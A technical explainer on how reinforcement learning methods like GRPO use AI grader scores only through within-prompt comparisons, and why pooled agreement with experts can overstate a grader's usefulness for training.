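# Testing whether AI graders rank responses to the same prompt as experts do

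## What group-relative training takes from a grader's scores

An AI grader is a language model that scores another language model's responses. Developers use graders when no program can check an answer. They can check code with a test suite and a sum against a known solution, but neither method helps them tell good medical advice from mediocre advice. The grader's scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

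The training methods now in widest use compare several responses to the same prompt with one another and ignore the general level of the scores. They depend on the grader's within-prompt ranking, meaning the order in which it places responses to one prompt and the gaps between their scores. A grader can get these wrong even when each of its scores is close to the expert's. The natural check before training, comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores for the same responses, can therefore mislead badly.

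### From a rubric to a score

Graders usually work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example for a question about what to do when someone has chest pain. A response earns 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning a call to the emergency services, and 1 for naming the warning signs that make the case more urgent. It loses 2 points for unsafe instructions about medication.

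The grader takes the criteria one at a time and returns a yes or a no for each. A simple way to combine the verdicts is the weighted share of criteria met, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used as a training reward:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Without the deduction, a chest-pain answer that meets both emergency criteria but omits the warning signs scores 4/5, or 0.8. Gunjal and colleagues used no deductions. They phrased common errors positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by not making the error. Their rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria, with essential criteria weighted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which, like the weighted criteria, gives each response a single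 number.

### One training step

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics. According to Gao, Shi and colleagues in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), methods of this family have since become the default for finetuning language models with reinforcement learning. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the estimate.

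A step begins with a prompt, to which the policy produces a group of G responses. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The grader scores each response, giving r_1 to r_G, and the training program converts each score into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's scores, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. The program attaches A_i to every token (a word or piece of a word) in response i, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of responses with positive advantages more probable and those of responses with negative advantages less probable. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting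 away from a reference copy of itself. The slightly altered policy then answers new prompts.

The grader's scores affect training only through the advantages. Training raises the probability of a response that scores 0.8 if its group averages 0.6, and lowers it if the group averages 0.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes the advantage as depending entirely on a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt.

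### What the formula throws away

Suppose a grader is harsher than the experts and takes 0.3 off every response in a group. The mean falls by 0.3 as well, so each response keeps its distance from the mean, and the standard deviation stays where it was. Nothing changes. Or suppose the grader squeezes all its scores into half the range. Every distance from the mean halves, the standard deviation halves too, and the ratio survives. In general, if the scores become k·r_i + c, with k positive, then

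(k·r_i + c − k·mean − c) / (k·std) = (r_i − mean) / std

and the advantages are the same as before. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note this invariance and rewrite the formula so that it contains only differences between pairs of scores. The numerator, for instance, is the average of r_i − r_j over all the responses in the group.

The constants c and k can differ between prompts. A grader that scores cardiology responses harshly and poetry responses leniently gives the policy the same advantages as a grader with one standard for both, provided it applies the same standard to every response to a given prompt.

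If every response in a group meets a rubric criterion, or every response fails it, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and cancels out, whatever its weight. The policy learns only from the criteria on which its responses differ, so marking the other criteria correctly adds nothing to the training signal. The division by total weight in the rubric score also cancels out. Gunjal and colleagues include it to make scores comparable across prompts, but all responses to one prompt share a rubric, so the division only multiplies their scores by the same positive constant.

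In practice, rescaling a grader's scores can change the advantages slightly. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which computes advantages directly from a weighted-share rubric score, adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability. The effect of rescaling is negligible as long as the spread of the scores is much larger than the constant. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a bias in dividing by the standard deviation, which gives different questions different weights, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. Under Dr. GRPO, a uniform shift in the scores still cancels, but doubling the gaps between them doubles the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small random differences between a grader's scores.

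### Order, and spacing too

People who work with GRPO often say that only the order of the scores matters. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine translation, comes close to this view. It states that GRPO depends on accurate ranking within the group and that any inversion in the ranking misleads the policy.

When a group has two responses with different scores, their advantages depend only on which one scored higher. The mean lies halfway between the scores, so each score is half the gap away from it, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives +1 for the higher-scoring response and −1 for the lower-scoring one, whether the gap was 0.01 or 0.5.

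The advantages in group-relative training depend on the distances between a grader's scores as well as their order. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 1 give advantages of about −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, while scores of 0, 0.9 and 1, which have the same order, give −1.41, +0.59 and +0.82. The middle response loses probability in the first case and gains it in the second. A grader that orders responses perfectly can therefore still move a response's probability in the wrong direction by misjudging the distances. A ranking error, in turn, can do limited harm. If a grader swaps two responses that both belong well above the group mean, training still reinforces both, but in the wrong proportions.

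DeepSeekMath presents this sensitivity as a strength because it lets GRPO reinforce and penalize responses by differing amounts, whereas the simpler method in its comparison reinforced all correct answers equally and did not penalize wrong ones. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, treat it as a weakness. They argue that reward models (scoring models trained on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other) are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. Their method keeps only the ranks, giving the top response +2, the bottom one −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. For GOPO, unlike GRPO, the shorthand is true for groups of any size.

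### When every score is the same

If all the scores in a group are equal, each one equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Normalizing them gives 0/0, which the program sets to 0 by convention. The grader's scores then don't raise or lower the probability of any response, and the prompt contributes only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Producing and grading the responses still takes as much computation as for any other group.

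Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often all the answers in a group get the same mark when an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the probability for a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time and about 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Across the roughly 215,000 problems in the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others to replace them.

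The 44% figure does not carry over to rubric scores, which can take many more than two values. In the mathematical case, though, the ties are correct, because the tied answers were all right or all wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a worse kind of tie. Language models grading translations one at a time often gave the same top score to candidates of plainly different quality, hiding differences that training could have learned from.

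### A close grader and a distant one

In an invented example, experts score four responses to one prompt 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and two graders score the same four.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert score | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | |
| Grader A score | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| Grader B score | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
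| Expert advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 | |
| Grader A advantage | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | |
| Grader B advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 | |

Grader A's scores are always within 0.03 of the expert's. Every score Grader B gives is 0.40 too low, so it would look useless on the usual check of closeness to expert scores.

For training, Grader B is the better grader, which reverses the earlier verdict. Its scores are the expert scores minus a constant, and the constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, so the policy receives exactly the advantages the experts would have given it. Grader A's group average of 0.83 matches the experts' average, but GRPO subtracts that average, leaving only the errors in Grader A's individual scores. The best and the worst response both get an advantage of zero. The policy moves toward response 2, which the experts place below the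 group average, and away from response 3, which they place above it. Of the six pairs of responses, Grader A orders two correctly, reverses three and ties one.

So Grader A trains the policy worse, at least on this prompt, even though it is closer to the experts on every mark. Its scores differ from one another by at most 0.02, but dividing by their standard deviation (about 0.007) turns these small differences into advantages as large as any the experts' scores produce. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, Grader A's scores would still push the policy in the same wrong direction, but much more weakly.

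### Other uses of the same scores

Whether Grader A's fault matters depends on how developers use its scores. Grader A would work well for a developer who wants to discard any response below 0.75, but with Grader B the developer would discard all four responses.

In best-of-n selection, the developer draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the grader scores highest. As in group-relative training, a shift common to all the scores has no effect. Grader A would select response 2, which the experts score at 0.82, and Grader B would select response 4, which they score at 0.86. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example where a poor choice loses more quality, with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a grader ties all four, the choice is random and the expected quality drops from 0.90 to about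 0.74. Best-of-n requires less of a grader than GRPO in one respect, because it uses only which response scores highest, not the gaps between scores.

When developers compare whole models instead, they average scores over many prompts, so random mistakes about individual responses largely cancel. Landesberg accepts overall measures of agreement for this purpose. Yang and colleagues criticize grading responses one at a time, but they used it themselves to compare finished translation systems, giving the grader a human reference translation to make its scores more stable.

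However, averaging cannot remove an error that always favors the same model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five graders' rankings of nine systems with the ranking from human votes, using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 for identical orders and is near 0 for unrelated ones. Two graders scored 0.889 and two scored 0.667. The fifth scored 0.167, which, if there were no ties, means that it put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the voters.

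## Why overall agreement with experts can mislead

Developers who test a rubric grader before training usually measure label agreement, which is how often the grader and an expert agree on whether a response meets a given criterion. Others measure how strongly the grader's overall scores correlate with the expert's across the test set. Both measures combine results from all the prompts, which makes them poor guides to how a grader will behave in group-relative training.

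### Agreement on single criteria

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, trained a series of medical models with a variant of GRPO, using rubric scores as part of the reward. To save money, they trained their own small grader (8 billion parameters) on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A doctor then labeled 200 items, each pairing an answer with one criterion from its rubric. The small grader reached an F1 score of 0.81 against the doctor's labels, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.85. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 for the small grader and 0.72 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is also the official grader for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health questions with physician-written rubrics, and OpenAI also compared it with physicians criterion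 by criterion.

Such figures show that a grader can usually tell whether an answer meets a criterion, but they show very little about whether it ranks answers to the same question as experts do. The main HuatuoGPT-3 experiments used 10,000 rubric-graded questions. If the 200 items were drawn at random from those, only about two pairs would share a question, and even those might concern different criteria.

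Chen and colleagues also scored their trained 8B model and the standard Qwen3-8B with three different graders. The graders' scores for each model differed by up to seven points, but all three put the trained model 21 to 23 points ahead. This is reassuring about the comparison between the models, but each figure is an average over a whole benchmark and doesn't measure whether a grader can rank the eight answers in one training group.

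Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, came much closer to testing how graders order responses. They had people grade between two and six responses to each prompt against its rubric, for 500 general prompts and 500 expert ones in science and mathematics. They could have used those marks to score every response and compare the human ranking with each grader's, but they reported AUC on the individual criteria instead. AUC is the probability that the grader gives a higher output to a criterion people marked as met than to one they marked as unmet, and guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the average of the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. Averaged over all the graders tested, AUC was 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones. They chose GPT-4.1-mini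 as a compromise between AUC and cost, and trained with GRPO on its verdicts.

A grader could score above chance (0.5) on this test without reading any of the responses, by guessing from the wording of each criterion. Almost every response meets a criterion like "answers in the user's language", and few meet one like "derives the correct rate constant". In training, the guess would cancel out because it would be the same for every response in the group.

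A grader that marks individual criteria accurately can still often fail to rank two similar responses correctly. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one response meets eight of them while another meets seven of those eight. The grader gets each verdict right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The responses differ on only one criterion, but an error in any of the twenty verdicts changes the gap between their scores. The better response scores higher only 60% of the time. The two tie 24% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the remaining 16%.

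A grader's errors on two responses to the same prompt may not be independent. If it misapplies a criterion in the same way to both, it gives both the same wrong mark, which doesn't change their order. A grader with 90% label agreement may therefore rank responses rather poorly or very well.

### The two parts of a score

Correlation between whole scores has a similar weakness, and here the arithmetic is exact. Any score is the sum of the average score for its prompt and a deviation from that average:

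expert score = expert's mean for the prompt + deviation

grader score = grader's mean for the prompt + deviation

The mean score for a prompt reflects how good its responses are overall, which depends on things like the prompt's difficulty. The deviations from that mean show how the responses differ from each other. GRPO uses only the grader's deviations.

Pooled correlation is the correlation between grader and expert scores over all responses to all prompts together. Within-prompt correlation is the same calculation on the deviations alone. For each prompt the deviations add up to zero, which makes them uncorrelated with the prompt means. The covariance of the full scores is therefore the covariance of the means plus the covariance of the deviations, and dividing by the standard deviations gives

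r_pooled = √(B_e · B_g) · r_between + √(W_e · W_g) · r_within

Here B_e is the share of the variance in expert scores that lies between prompts, and W_e is the share within prompts. B_g and W_g are the same shares for the grader's scores, and r_between is the correlation between the experts' and the grader's mean scores for each prompt. When most of the variance lies between prompts, the last term contributes little to overall agreement, even though it is the only term that matters for GRPO.

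For an invented example, let the true quality of responses vary between prompts with a variance of 1.0 and within a prompt with a variance of 0.1. The experts measure quality exactly. The grader's score is the true quality plus a random error with a variance of 0.3, drawn afresh for each response. Since the error has nothing to do with quality, the covariance between grader and expert is simply the variance of quality:

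r_pooled = 1.1 / √(1.1 × 1.4) ≈ 0.89

r_within = 0.1 / √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.50

A developer who saw an overall correlation of 0.89 with experts would probably start training. If the scores follow normal distributions, this grader correctly orders about 85% of pairs of responses to different prompts, but only 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

The pooled correlation also depends on which prompts the developer tests, even when the grader and its within-prompt correlation stay the same. It drops to 0.50 if all the prompts are equally hard, since the variance between prompts is then zero, and rises to 0.99 if that variance is 10.

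Pooling can also make a good grader look worse than it is. Suppose a second grader's strictness has a variance of 2 across prompts, but its error on individual responses has a variance of only 0.01. Its pooled correlation is 0.59 and its within-prompt correlation is 0.95. Anyone choosing by pooled correlation would pick the first grader, which is much worse for GRPO.

### A metric that never reads the translation

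Before rubric rewards became common, machine translation researchers were already debating whether to compare scores across different source sentences. WMT, the annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest for metrics, which are programs that score translations, and ranks them by how well their scores match human ones. In the early contests, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so the organizers compared only translations that shared a source. Later, annotators scored each translation separately, which let the organizers pool translations of different sentences. They did so in 2021, arguing that grouping by source gave only a partial view, and again in 2023. One argument for pooling is that it is the only option that tests whether a metric can recognize a good translation in absolute terms.

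In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) showed how overall agreement with experts can mislead. They built "sentinel" metrics, which are deliberately handicapped programs that should rank near the bottom in a fair contest. One received only the source sentence, without the translation. They trained it on past human scores, so it could learn only what kinds of sentence tend to get bad translations. If sentences full of names are hard to translate, for instance, the metric can give every translation of such a sentence a low score and be right on average.

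The source-only metric ranked fourth on the 2023 Chinese–English data when all translations were pooled. (Metrics that the data could not separate statistically share a rank.) It beat COMET and BLEURT-20, two established metrics that use the translation, and GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4. When Perrella and colleagues grouped the translations by source sentence, the source-only metric fell to joint last because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. The researchers suspect that metrics trained to imitate human scores had learned some of the source-only metric's shortcuts, whereas GPT-4 had no such training.

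The equivalent in reinforcement learning would be a grader that read only the prompt. It might correlate fairly well with experts on a test that pools responses to different prompts, but it would give all responses to the same prompt the same score.

Ordinary metrics can also agree less with experts when translations are compared only with others of the same sentence. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) measured rank correlation with human scores on English–German data, first with all translations pooled and then within each source sentence, using samples of equal size. COMET's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.46. XCOMET-XL, a larger relative of COMET, scored higher than GEMBA-MQM on the pooled data (0.71 versus 0.62), but both scored 0.46 within source sentences. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.30 for BLEU, an old metric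 that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because BLEU was designed to compare several translations of the same text.

Grouping does not expose every shortcut. Another sentinel takes only the translation as input, so it can assess fluency but not whether the translation preserves the source's meaning. On English–German data from the 2024 contest, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 for this sentinel when pooled and 0.30 within source sentences. Translations of the same sentence differ in fluency, and fluency correlates with quality. An AI grader could similarly get some within-prompt correlation by rewarding polish alone.

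### An audit of 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the gap for an AI grader on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger model. The grader, which the paper lists as GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100.

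The correlation between the grader's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but 0.27 within prompts. When Landesberg used the grader to pick the best of the four candidates, it chose correctly 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The audit's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a grader obtains:

recovery = (quality of the grader's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

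Each quality here is an average over prompts. A perfect grader recovers 100% and a random one 0%. Recovery can be negative even if a grader doesn't systematically prefer worse responses. In the earlier example, one response has a quality of 0.90 and the other three about 0.70. A grader that picks the second-best response recovers about −27%, because that response is below the average of the four. In the audit, recovery was 21.0%.

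The variance shares explain most of the gap between the two correlations. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the grader's scores. By the formula for pooled correlation, the grader's ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47. With everything else unchanged, the pooled correlation would still have been 0.41 if the grader had no such ability, and only 0.63 if its ability were perfect.

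Ties made the problem worse. The grader used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and it gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. On 99% of prompts, two or more responses tied for the highest score, so the choice among them was random. When the grader gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the reference about which was better 67.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, asking the grader to compare responses directly broke most of the ties.

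In an idealized case, recovery (the grader's gain divided by the best possible gain) equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that quality and grader scores are both normally distributed within a prompt, on the same scale, with correlation ρ and no ties. The top-scoring response then has an expected quality of ρ times its score. Since the highest score is, on average, as large as the highest quality, recovery is ρ. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would give 27% recovery. Landesberg attributes the lower actual figure, 21.0%, to ties and departures from the normal model.

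Landesberg argues that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any value of recovery, depending on how much of the variance lies between prompts. Developers can also raise pooled correlation without changing how a grader orders responses. Recalibrating five graders' scores with a curve that never reverses the order of two scores improved pooled correlation by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

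### Five graders, and some bad answers

The pattern is not peculiar to one grader. Landesberg ran five others on a shared sample of 500 of the prompts.

| Grader | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
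| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Pooled correlation is higher than within-prompt correlation for every grader. It also ranks the five graders in the same order as their recovery, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. So a developer who chose a grader by pooled correlation on this sample would have chosen well but overestimated how good it was. Five graders are too few to generalize from, and the translation metrics show that the order can change. But all five graded responses to the same prompts, so none could look better because its test set was more varied. Comparing pooled correlations from different papers is much riskier.

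The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of prompts, because including obvious failures in a test set makes a grader look better on every measure, even those designed for ranking. The main audit left out a fifth response to each prompt in the Chatbot Arena data, which came from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding those responses raised the original grader's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. In pairs containing an unhelpful response, the grader identified it 98.2% of the time when it gave the two responses different scores, but it was no better than before at ranking the other responses. Subtracting prompt means does not prevent this inflation, because a terrible answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt.

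### How far the audit reaches

For the main audit, Landesberg took the reference scores as given from an existing dataset, and they are not expert rankings. A language model probably produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what looks like the same collection, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five Llama configurations, and says its reference scores came from GPT-5.

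If the labels are the same ones, two of the results need care. GPT-5.2 might lead the other graders partly because it resembles the related model that wrote the labels. The main audit would also have compared GPT-5 with itself under different settings, and 0.47 would be a strangely low correlation for that, especially next to 0.87 for GPT-5.2. The particular numbers depend on who wrote the labels, but the split into two kinds of variance does not.

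A smaller test avoids the difficulty by using 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, where every response is either correct or incorrect. Within-prompt differences made up 70% of the variance in the labels, so differences between prompts had less effect on the pooled correlation. As the formula predicts, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within prompts. Recovery was 30%, so the grader was still not very good at choosing between responses.

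A weak grader can compare whole configurations well even if it is poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano, a very cheap model, to compare the five configurations, after calibrating its scores against a sample of GPT-5's. On average, it ordered 94% of the pairs of configurations correctly. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano on choosing between responses to the same prompt, with GPT-5.2 as the reference, its recovery was 2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the reference models differ, but errors average out only when comparing whole configurations.

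None of these tests involved training a model, and Landesberg offers the link to reinforcement learning as an analogy. The candidates in the main audit come from several configurations, whereas the responses in a GRPO group all come from one model.

In one pilot, a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 24 prompts four times each. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.70, which many developers would accept, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and 69.4% of pairs tied. GPT-4.1-mini found the best of the four answers 27.4% of the time and recovered 2.2% of the possible gain. These numbers are rough because the pilot had only 96 answers. Still, the same grader had recovered 43.6% of the possible gain on the 500-prompt sample, where its pooled correlation was lower and the candidates came from different configurations.

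## Why similar, good responses are hard to order

Landesberg's grader was much better at spotting deliberately unhelpful responses than at ordering ordinary ones. A GRPO group contains few pairs that are this easy to order, because all its responses come from one policy, which produces fewer bad responses as it learns. The remaining responses are fairly good and differ only slightly, so they are the hardest for a grader to order.

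### A small gap and constant noise

Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of the response plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for every response. If two responses differ in quality by Δ, their scores differ by Δ plus the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of σ√2. The grader orders the pair correctly when the errors don't outweigh the gap:

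P(correct order) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| True gap between the responses | Chance of ordering them correctly |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 92% |
| σ | 76% |
| 0.5σ | 64% |
| 0.1σ | 53% |

The grader is equally precise in every row, so its accuracy at ordering pairs depends on the responses as much as on the grader. That accuracy can fall during training simply because the policy's responses have become more alike.

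Averaging several gradings of each response reduces the error in its score, but slowly. A pair with a gap of 0.1σ would need 400 gradings of each response to be ordered as reliably as a pair with a gap of 2σ graded once, and this would work only if the grader's errors were independent from one grading to the next.

Similar responses are harder to order even when errors are not normally distributed. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the lemma that two responses stay in the right order if the error in the estimated gap between them is smaller than the gap. An error too small to reverse a wide gap can therefore reverse a narrow one.

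### Full marks for everyone

A second problem with rubric scores is that yes-or-no criteria allow only a few different totals, so responses of different quality can tie even if the grader never makes a mistake. The chest-pain rubric described earlier, with weights of 2, 2, 1 and −2, has 16 possible sets of verdicts but only eight totals, from −2 to 5. Two responses that fully satisfy it both score 5, even if one opens with the advice to call an ambulance and the other puts it below three paragraphs about heartburn.

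Ties become more common as the policy improves. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and each response meets each criterion independently with the same probability. If every verdict is correct, the tie rates are as follows.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Pairs that tie | Groups of eight in which all scores tie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 64% | 13% |
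| 98% | 83% | 45% |

A policy that meets 95% of the criteria can still improve, since more than a fifth of its responses miss at least one. But most pairs of responses already get the same score, and the score doesn't reflect any difference in quality that the five criteria leave out. Unequal weights produce more distinct totals, but they also give some criteria much more influence over the order than others, and two responses that meet every criterion still tie.

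Graders that give one overall rating also give scores that are close together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) covers 12 graders and 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. The graders Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 each gave the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8.

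Language models asked to compare two texts directly do not always choose one. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared pairs of passages by their relevance to a search query. When they named a winner, every model was right more than 85% of the time, and Qwen reached 93% on one of the two test sets. Most of their errors came from calling a tie between passages of different quality. The models' confidence did not help identify these errors. Gemma's average confidence, for example, was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

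### The same plan in different words

Some of a grader's error comes from how a response presents its content. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, measured this with travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things. They adapted each of five real requests to groups of two, three, five and eight travelers, then prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan for every group, for a total of 60 plans.

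Zheng and colleagues then made 55 versions of each plan. Some versions discussed the travelers in a different order, some turned prose into bullet points, and others paraphrased the text. The itinerary, the prices and how well the plan met each traveler's needs stayed the same. A language model did part of the rewriting, working from a structured record of the plan's facts so that it wouldn't add or drop any. The researchers assume that a person would give every version of a plan the same score.

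Three graders (Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) scored the versions from 1 to 10. The table gives the variance of the scores across versions of the same plan, averaged over the three graders.

| Travelers | Poor plans | Middling plans | Good plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

With five or eight travelers, scores for the same good or middling plan had a standard deviation of more than one point on a ten-point scale. Some of this variation is run-to-run noise. When the graders scored identical text five times, the variance for good and middling plans with eight travelers was 0.42, a standard deviation of about 0.65 points.

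The poor plans got much steadier scores, except in parties of two. Zheng and colleagues think this is because those scores averaged roughly 2.5 to 3.2, near the bottom of the scale, and had little room to vary. Scores near the top would presumably be steady for the same reason, but they would also be tied.

A developer who checks for noise by grading the same text twice would miss most of it. With its randomness turned off, Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text the same score. But changing only the order in which a weekend trip plan discussed its three travelers (a photographer, someone with limited mobility and someone with a tight schedule) moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five such orderings ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

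Yes-or-no criteria did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini grade the good and middling plans in several ways. For eight travelers, the variance across versions was 2.22 for a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 1.57 for a single overall rating, and 0.82 for a rubric that combined five separate ratings with fixed weights. When a checklist verdict flips, the total changes by that question's full weight, whereas a rating can change by a small amount. The comparison is slightly unfair to the checklist, which might also separate plans of different quality more widely, an effect these variances don't measure.

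The effect of presentation noise in GRPO depends on how the responses in a group differ. If all eight plans discuss the travelers in the same order, that order may affect their scores similarly, and its effect may largely cancel. The noise does harm when the policy varies its presentation between responses. If the grader consistently favors one layout, the error is systematic rather than noise, and the policy will learn that layout.

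### How often an advantage has the right sign

GRPO compares each response with its group's mean rather than with one other response, so the relevant error is the response's own error minus the group's average error. If the errors are independent with variance σ², this difference has variance σ²(1 − 1/G) in a group of G responses. That is slightly below σ² because the response's own error is part of the average.

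Zheng and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, as the variance of true quality within the group divided by σ². For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, they derive

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

For groups of eight, the probability is 98% at an SNR of 4, 86% at 1, 78% at 0.5 and 63% at 0.1. At an SNR of 0.1, training pushes more than a third of such responses in the wrong direction. Larger groups don't help, since at an SNR of 1 the probability is about 84% however many responses the policy produces.

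Presentation alone added an error of about one point for the larger travel parties. With an error that size, the true quality of the plans in a group must have a standard deviation of about one point to reach an SNR of 1, which is a large spread for eight attempts by the same model.

If the expert scores are exact, the SNR also equals r²/(1 − r²), where r is the within-prompt correlation. A grader with a within-prompt correlation of 0.50 has an SNR of one third and gets the sign right 73% of the time. In Landesberg's main audit, the correlation was 0.27, which gives an SNR of 0.08 and the right sign 62% of the time.

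Zheng and colleagues call the formula optimistic, mainly because many responses lie less than one standard deviation from the mean. At half a standard deviation, the 86% falls to 70%. Real graders also have systematic biases, such as a preference for longer responses, which the independent-noise model leaves out. Zheng and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that correlated errors across responses to the same prompt lower the effective SNR. When the correlation comes from an error common to the whole group, that error cancels and the signs become more reliable.

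### Dividing by a small spread

Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves the sign of each advantage alone but changes how strongly each group influences the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, show why this is a problem for groups of similar responses. They write each score as true quality plus noise,

r_i = f_i + ε_i

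where the noise has variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ², and GRPO divides by its square root. After the division, the advantages in every group have a variance of 1, and the share of it that comes from noise is

τ² / (Var(f) + τ²)

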